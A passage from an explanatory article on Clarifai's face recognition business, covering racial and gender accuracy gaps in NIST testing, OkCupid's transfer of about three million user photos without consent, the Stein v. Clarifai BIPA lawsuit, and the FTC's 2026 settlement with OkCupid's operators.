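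The company described the result as "substantially more accurate and the accuracy is consistent between race and gender groups", without giving a figure. A year earlier, *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) had used almost the same sentence about a model trained on its own public dataset of 108,501 photos, balanced across seven groups that are nearly identical to Clarifai's. The main difference is that *FairFace* has "on novel datasets" after "accurate", meaning that the model had been tested on photos from outside the dataset. Clarifai may have trained on the *FairFace* photos or only borrowed the wording, but either way its claim of consistent accuracy could rest on Kärkkäinen and Joo's test of their own model. The claim was also about estimating race, sex and age, so it gave a buyer no reason to think that the recognition model had improved.

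### NIST's tests and the field today

NIST runs the tests that could best settle this question. To measure false matches, it compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 pairs match wrongly overall, then divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's. Such a result would have supplied nearly all the information missing from O'Sullivan's 10% figure.

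It is unclear whether Clarifai ever entered NIST's tests. PrivateID tells buyers that Clarifai does not prominently publish NIST results. PrivateID is a competitor, though, and a company can take a test without advertising its score. A government customer had good reason to ask for a NIST score.

A Clarifai model with similar error rates across groups would have been unusual in 2019. According to *SensitiveLoss* (2020), NIST set thresholds at which algorithms falsely matched one white man in 1,000, and found that all but two of 167 algorithms were more than twice as likely to misidentify Black women, with some up to 40 times as likely.

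Algorithms have become far more accurate since, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that the gaps between groups remain. The paper puts error rates in NIST's evaluations at around one in 1,000, depending on conditions. Surveillance photos are much harder to match, and the gaps seem to be larger for them, though nobody can measure them well. The Federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. No public record names a police force as a Clarifai customer, so these cases are evidence about the technology, not about Clarifai's models.

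They also show how much depends on how the software is used. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. A model with equal error rates across groups could have made the same mistake. Having an officer confirm each match is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on the same pairs that people find hard.

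### The objection to estimating sex and race at all

Another problem with demographic models, which higher accuracy would not fix, is that a person's appearance may not match their sex or race. Scheuerman and colleagues considered Clarifai's wording the most careful among the gender classification services they examined, because it returned "masculine" or "feminine" as a "gender appearance" while the others used "male" and "female" or their initials. But the model still had to choose one. It rated a young woman standing beside a statue 0.500002 likely to be female and 0.49997 likely to be male, and software that kept only the label would have recorded her as female without showing how close the scores were. The researchers set the accuracy for people who are neither men nor women at zero without running a test, because none of the available labels could be right.

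*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that gender is a matter of self-identification and so cannot be determined from a photo. This is a strong objection to a border agency recording the model's guess as a fact about a traveller. It is weaker when police are looking for someone a witness described as a man in his twenties, because the witness was also judging by appearance. Race poses the same difficulty, and Clarifai's seven categories have no place for a person of mixed descent. A high average accuracy can hide consistent errors on people the categories don't fit.

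Correct classifications can also do harm, as Raji and colleagues argue about sex classification. The danger is easier to see with race. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 passers-by in the station are men who look Middle Eastern, and police are searching for one of them. A model that recognises 80% of such men would flag about 1,600 people for police to look into. A perfect model would flag all 2,000, of whom 1,999 have nothing to do with the case.

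## The OkCupid photos and the question of consent

A face model has to learn from people's photos, even if its error rates are equal for every group. In September 2014, when Clarifai was about a year old, Zeiler emailed Maxwell Krohn, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, to ask for its data. He wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and had "just realized that OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai got the photos, and nobody asked the people in them for consent.

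### The transfer

The fullest account comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law against deceptive business practices and sued OkCupid's operators in March 2026. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return. The companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data.

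The FTC alleges that OkCupid agreed to give Clarifai the photos because all its founders had invested in Clarifai. One was still OkCupid's president, and another ran Match Group, LLC, part of the dating business that had bought OkCupid in 2011. Privacy Guides' *OkCupid Settles After Selling 3 Million Photos to a Facial Recognition Company* (2026) therefore wrongly describes a sale in its headline, but the founders stood to gain if the photos made Clarifai more valuable.

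It is less clear who handed the photos over. Ellis wrote that Krohn provided them from his personal email account, while the FTC alleges that OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. Both accounts could be true, but a founder acting privately would give OkCupid some basis for denying that it had released anything. When users asked in 2019, OkCupid told them that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. The FTC calls this denial part of a long effort to conceal the transfer.

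The number of people affected is also unknown. PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026) at one point refers to three million users, but the FTC counted photos, and many people upload several. Stein had uploaded about five. If everyone had uploaded that many, the photos would show about 600,000 people.

### The broken promise

OkCupid promised in its 2014 privacy policy not to share personal information except as the policy described, or after telling users and letting them opt out. The policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and other companies in the same corporate family, or when the law required it. Clarifai was none of these, and no court had ordered the transfer. OkCupid also didn't tell users about Clarifai's request or let them opt out.

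Match could argue in its defence that the profiles were public anyway. In November 2014, two months after the transfer, the FTC questioned OkCupid in an unrelated investigation. OkCupid answered that it had shared users' personal information with outsiders only in aggregated or anonymised form. The FTC closed that investigation in 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Match Grp* (2023), Match attributes the closure to evidence that users knew others could see and use their profiles.

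Anyone who posts a photo on a dating site accepts that strangers will look at it and that some may copy it. But OkCupid's promise was about what the company itself would do, and a stranger browsing profiles would not normally receive millions of photos in bulk with demographic and location data attached. The photos' visibility to strangers also doesn't justify OkCupid's answer to the FTC. If the transfer happened as the FTC alleges, that answer was almost certainly false, because a clear photo of someone's face is hardly anonymous.

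### What the photos trained

Ellis wrote that Clarifai built a face database from the photos, made face templates from it, and used it to develop and train its face recognition algorithms. She described the demographic model separately and did not link it to the photos. Reuters refers to "facial-recognition models" trained on the photos, but describes Clarifai's face recognition as technology that identifies people and can also analyse age, race and gender. By that description, the photos could have trained models for identification, demographic analysis or both.

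The OkCupid data would have suited training a network either to recognise people or to estimate their age or sex. Recognition requires several photos of each person, which a dating profile often has. Estimating age or sex requires photos labelled with those traits, and OkCupid supplied demographic information. This does not establish how Clarifai used the data.

The scale of the training is also uncertain. Ellis, following Stein's complaint, referred to "thousands" of templates, far fewer than three million photos could produce. Clarifai publicly listed the training data for only one recognition model, the 512-number version, which used two research collections and not the OkCupid photos. It is reasonably well established that the photos helped to develop Clarifai's face recognition, but not which products contained the results.

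### Whether fairer models could justify it

OkCupid explained in 2019 that Clarifai had approached it about working together to build unbiased AI and facial recognition. Stein also reports that Clarifai asked about "collaborating", but doesn't mention bias.

The aim would have been good. Networks trained on too few people from a group tend to make more errors on that group, and press photos of celebrities are a poor sample of the public. A dating site has photos of ordinary people in ordinary light. A woman whose face border gates often fail to recognise would benefit from a model trained on more faces like hers.

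But there is little evidence that this was the purpose. The quoted part of Zeiler's email discusses the amount of data, not its balance. OkCupid and Clarifai had no agreement to collaborate, and Clarifai provided no services. Clarifai's celebrity model still did worse on darker faces in Raji and colleagues' 2019 audit. That model is not known to have used the OkCupid photos, but even three million pictures can leave such a gap if nobody balances them by group.

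Fairness didn't require secrecy either. If OkCupid had asked its users and received permission for only one photo in twenty, Clarifai would still have had about 150,000, more than the entire balanced FairFace set. But the people who agree may not be typical. If Black users distrusted face recognition more than white users did and refused more often, a dataset built with consent would be less balanced than one built in secret. A company could respond by recruiting and paying more people from the missing groups, but Clarifai saved that money and time by emailing an investor for the photos.

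People in those groups might also have good reason to refuse, since a model that recognises them more accurately makes them easier for the police to track. Someone could reasonably want airport face scans to work equally well for everyone and still not want her dating photos to help build a product that Clarifai was willing to sell to governments.

### Stein v. Clarifai

Illinois had a law that seemed to fit the case, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The state passed it in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, which supplied biometric scanners to shops. The bankruptcy had raised fears that customers' biometric records would be sold, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

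BIPA covers scans of face geometry, so Stein's claim was about the templates Clarifai made more than the photos. Before obtaining such a scan, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and must get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the scans, and it may not profit from them. Stein alleged that Clarifai had broken all these rules. She sued in February 2020 on behalf of Illinois residents in the same position and added a claim for unjust enrichment.

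Stein alleged that Clarifai had taken biometric data from more than 60,000 OkCupid users in Illinois, and sought $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. At one violation per person, the damages would exceed $60 million at the lower rate and $300 million at the higher one.

In March 2021 Ellis dismissed the case because her court had no jurisdiction over Clarifai, without deciding whether the company had broken BIPA. A court in Illinois can hear such a claim against an out-of-state company only if the company aimed the relevant conduct at Illinois. Clarifai was incorporated in Delaware and based in New York, and it had no office or staff in Illinois.

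Stein relied on two connections. The first was Corazon, a Chicago venture capital fund that had invested in Clarifai. Krohn was a principal of the fund, but Ellis found no basis for inferring that he had sent the photos on its behalf, and Clarifai stated that he lived in New York or New Jersey. The second was Clarifai's sale of the demographic model to two Illinois customers, which had earned it about seven cents.

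Ellis held that this was far too little to show that Clarifai had targeted Illinois. She contrasted Clarifai with Clearview AI, another face recognition company, which had sold to Illinois organisations and negotiated a contract with the Illinois Secretary of State.

One part of Ellis's reasoning looks weaker since the FTC published its complaint. Clarifai told the court that it didn't know where the OkCupid users lived, and Ellis relied on this because Stein had not rebutted it. The FTC now alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai each user's location information. Both could be true if Clarifai never looked at the locations, or if they were too vague to identify a state. Stein could still have used the allegation to dispute Clarifai's claim, but it might not have saved her case, since knowing that some users live in Illinois is not the same as targeting the state.

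Stein could have sued again in New York or Delaware, because Ellis dismissed the case without prejudice, but it isn't clear whether she did. She would also have faced Clarifai's argument that BIPA doesn't apply to conduct outside Illinois, which Ellis never had to rule on. Timing could also have been a problem. Her proposed class covered face scans that Clarifai had obtained since February 2015, five years before she sued, but Clarifai had received the photos in September 2014. She would probably have had to show that it made the templates at least five months later.

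### The other photo deal

Stein and Ellis mention a second source of faces. In 2019 Zeiler revealed that Clarifai had signed an agreement with a large social media company to train face recognition on its users' images. He did not name the company, and it is not publicly known how many images Clarifai received, if any.

A signed agreement is an improvement on the OkCupid transfer because it can at least limit what the buyer does. But the social media company was agreeing to the use of other people's faces. Whether its users had meaningfully consented would depend on what it had told them, which outsiders can't check without knowing the company's name. The deal doesn't prove, as Stein claimed, that Clarifai's "surreptitious harvesting" was continuing, because the users may have been told. Still, it suggests that Clarifai saw user photos from other companies as a regular source of training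 data. O'Sullivan's complaint that same year about the request to download Insecam footage suggests something similar.

### The FTC's six-year investigation

The New York Times asked Match for comment on 11 July 2019, two days before it published its story about the photos. By the end of July, Match had finished an internal investigation and written to Clarifai, demanding that it stop accessing Match's systems and destroy any profile images it had copied, along with anything derived from them. Match was treating Clarifai as if it had taken the photos without permission, although OkCupid's founder had supplied them.

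The story led the FTC to open an investigation, and in March 2020 it sent Match a formal demand for documents and answers. Match produced about 600 pages by the end of May, but the FTC considered this inadequate and later called five current or former staff to testify. Match eventually listed 271 items it was withholding, in whole or in part, as confidential legal material.

In May 2022 the FTC went to court over 136 of the documents. The FTC argued that Match's claims of legal privilege were "improper and overbroad", according to The National Law Review's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022). Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users' biometric data privacy kept quiet* reported that Match then asked the court to seal the case and let it argue under a pseudonym. In June 2022 a judge refused to seal the whole case. In May 2023 the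 court refused to keep most of the record sealed and rejected Match's request to search for evidence that the FTC had acted in bad faith.

The FTC says it eventually enforced its demand. On 30 March 2026 it filed a complaint against Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, which operates OkCupid, along with a settlement that both companies had already signed.

Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. This is probably because the case was about OkCupid deceiving its users by breaking a promise to them, and Clarifai had promised them nothing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) gives a different reason, that Clarifai received the data through a request "rather than initiating the transfer", but the request started the transfer. A law against deception may not cover a company that asked for the photos and benefited from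 them.

### What OkCupid agreed to

News reports describe the settlement variously as permanent and as lasting 20 years. Both descriptions have a basis in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which "permanently" forbids misrepresentation but expires 20 years after a judge enters it. Other duties are shorter:

| Duty of OkCupid's operators | How long it lasts |
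|---|---|
| Not to misrepresent how OkCupid collects, uses, shares or protects personal information | 20 years |
| To give the order to directors and to managers responsible for privacy statements | 10 years |
| To report relevant changes in company structure | 10 years |
| To create records of privacy complaints and compliance | 10 years, keeping each record for 5 |
| To file a sworn compliance report | Once, after a year |

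The ban covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, not Match's other brands, such as Tinder and Hinge. It also leaves OkCupid free to share photos with a face recognition company, as long as OkCupid describes its practices truthfully. A sentence deep in a privacy policy might satisfy the rule against deception, but few users would read it, and it falls well short of the written consent that BIPA requires.

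OkCupid's operators neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid nothing. Reuters notes that the FTC had no power to fine them for these violations. The order's other omissions are harder to excuse. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that many earlier FTC privacy orders required a continuing compliance programme or notice to the people affected, and this one requires neither. The order also doesn't require anyone to delete the photos.

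The settlement has legal force only once a judge signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in mid-April 2026, and there is no clear record of a signature since. No new lawsuit over the transfer has come to light. The *Baker v Match complaint* (2022) began an earlier BIPA case against OkCupid's operator and other Match companies, but it concerns their own handling of biometric data and does not appear to involve Clarifai.

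### Clarifai deletes the photos

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the OkCupid data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also removed any models built from that data and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesman dismissed the criticism as "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

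Trahan was right that the settlement was weak, since Clarifai's deletion went further than anything the FTC had required of OkCupid. But the public has only Clarifai's word that the deletion happened. Reuters saw the certification about the data, while the statement about the models comes through Trahan's office. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use. The date of the deletion is also unclear. If it was in April 2026, Clarifai had kept the photos for more than eleven years, almost seven of them after Match demanded their destruction.

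Deleting the models mattered because a trained network retains what it learned from the photos even after they are deleted. But Clarifai can delete only the copies it controls. It let customers install its software on their own machines, where a model trained on the OkCupid photos could still be running. Clarifai's assurance that it had not shared "the data" doesn't rule this out, because a customer can receive a model without the photos used to train it. Engineers also often build a new model by adjusting an old one, and Clarifai has not explained whether it counted models adapted from the original ones as trained on the photos.

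Deletion also cannot undo the models' past use. If a police force or an army used one of them to search for someone, it has already acted on the result. Clarifai keeps whatever money and engineering experience it gained from them.

Deletion also harms the users, because it removes evidence. Outside researchers can no longer test whether the photos made the models fairer, as OkCupid's explanation implied they would. Someone who had an OkCupid account in September 2014 may no longer be able to find out whether Clarifai had her photos.
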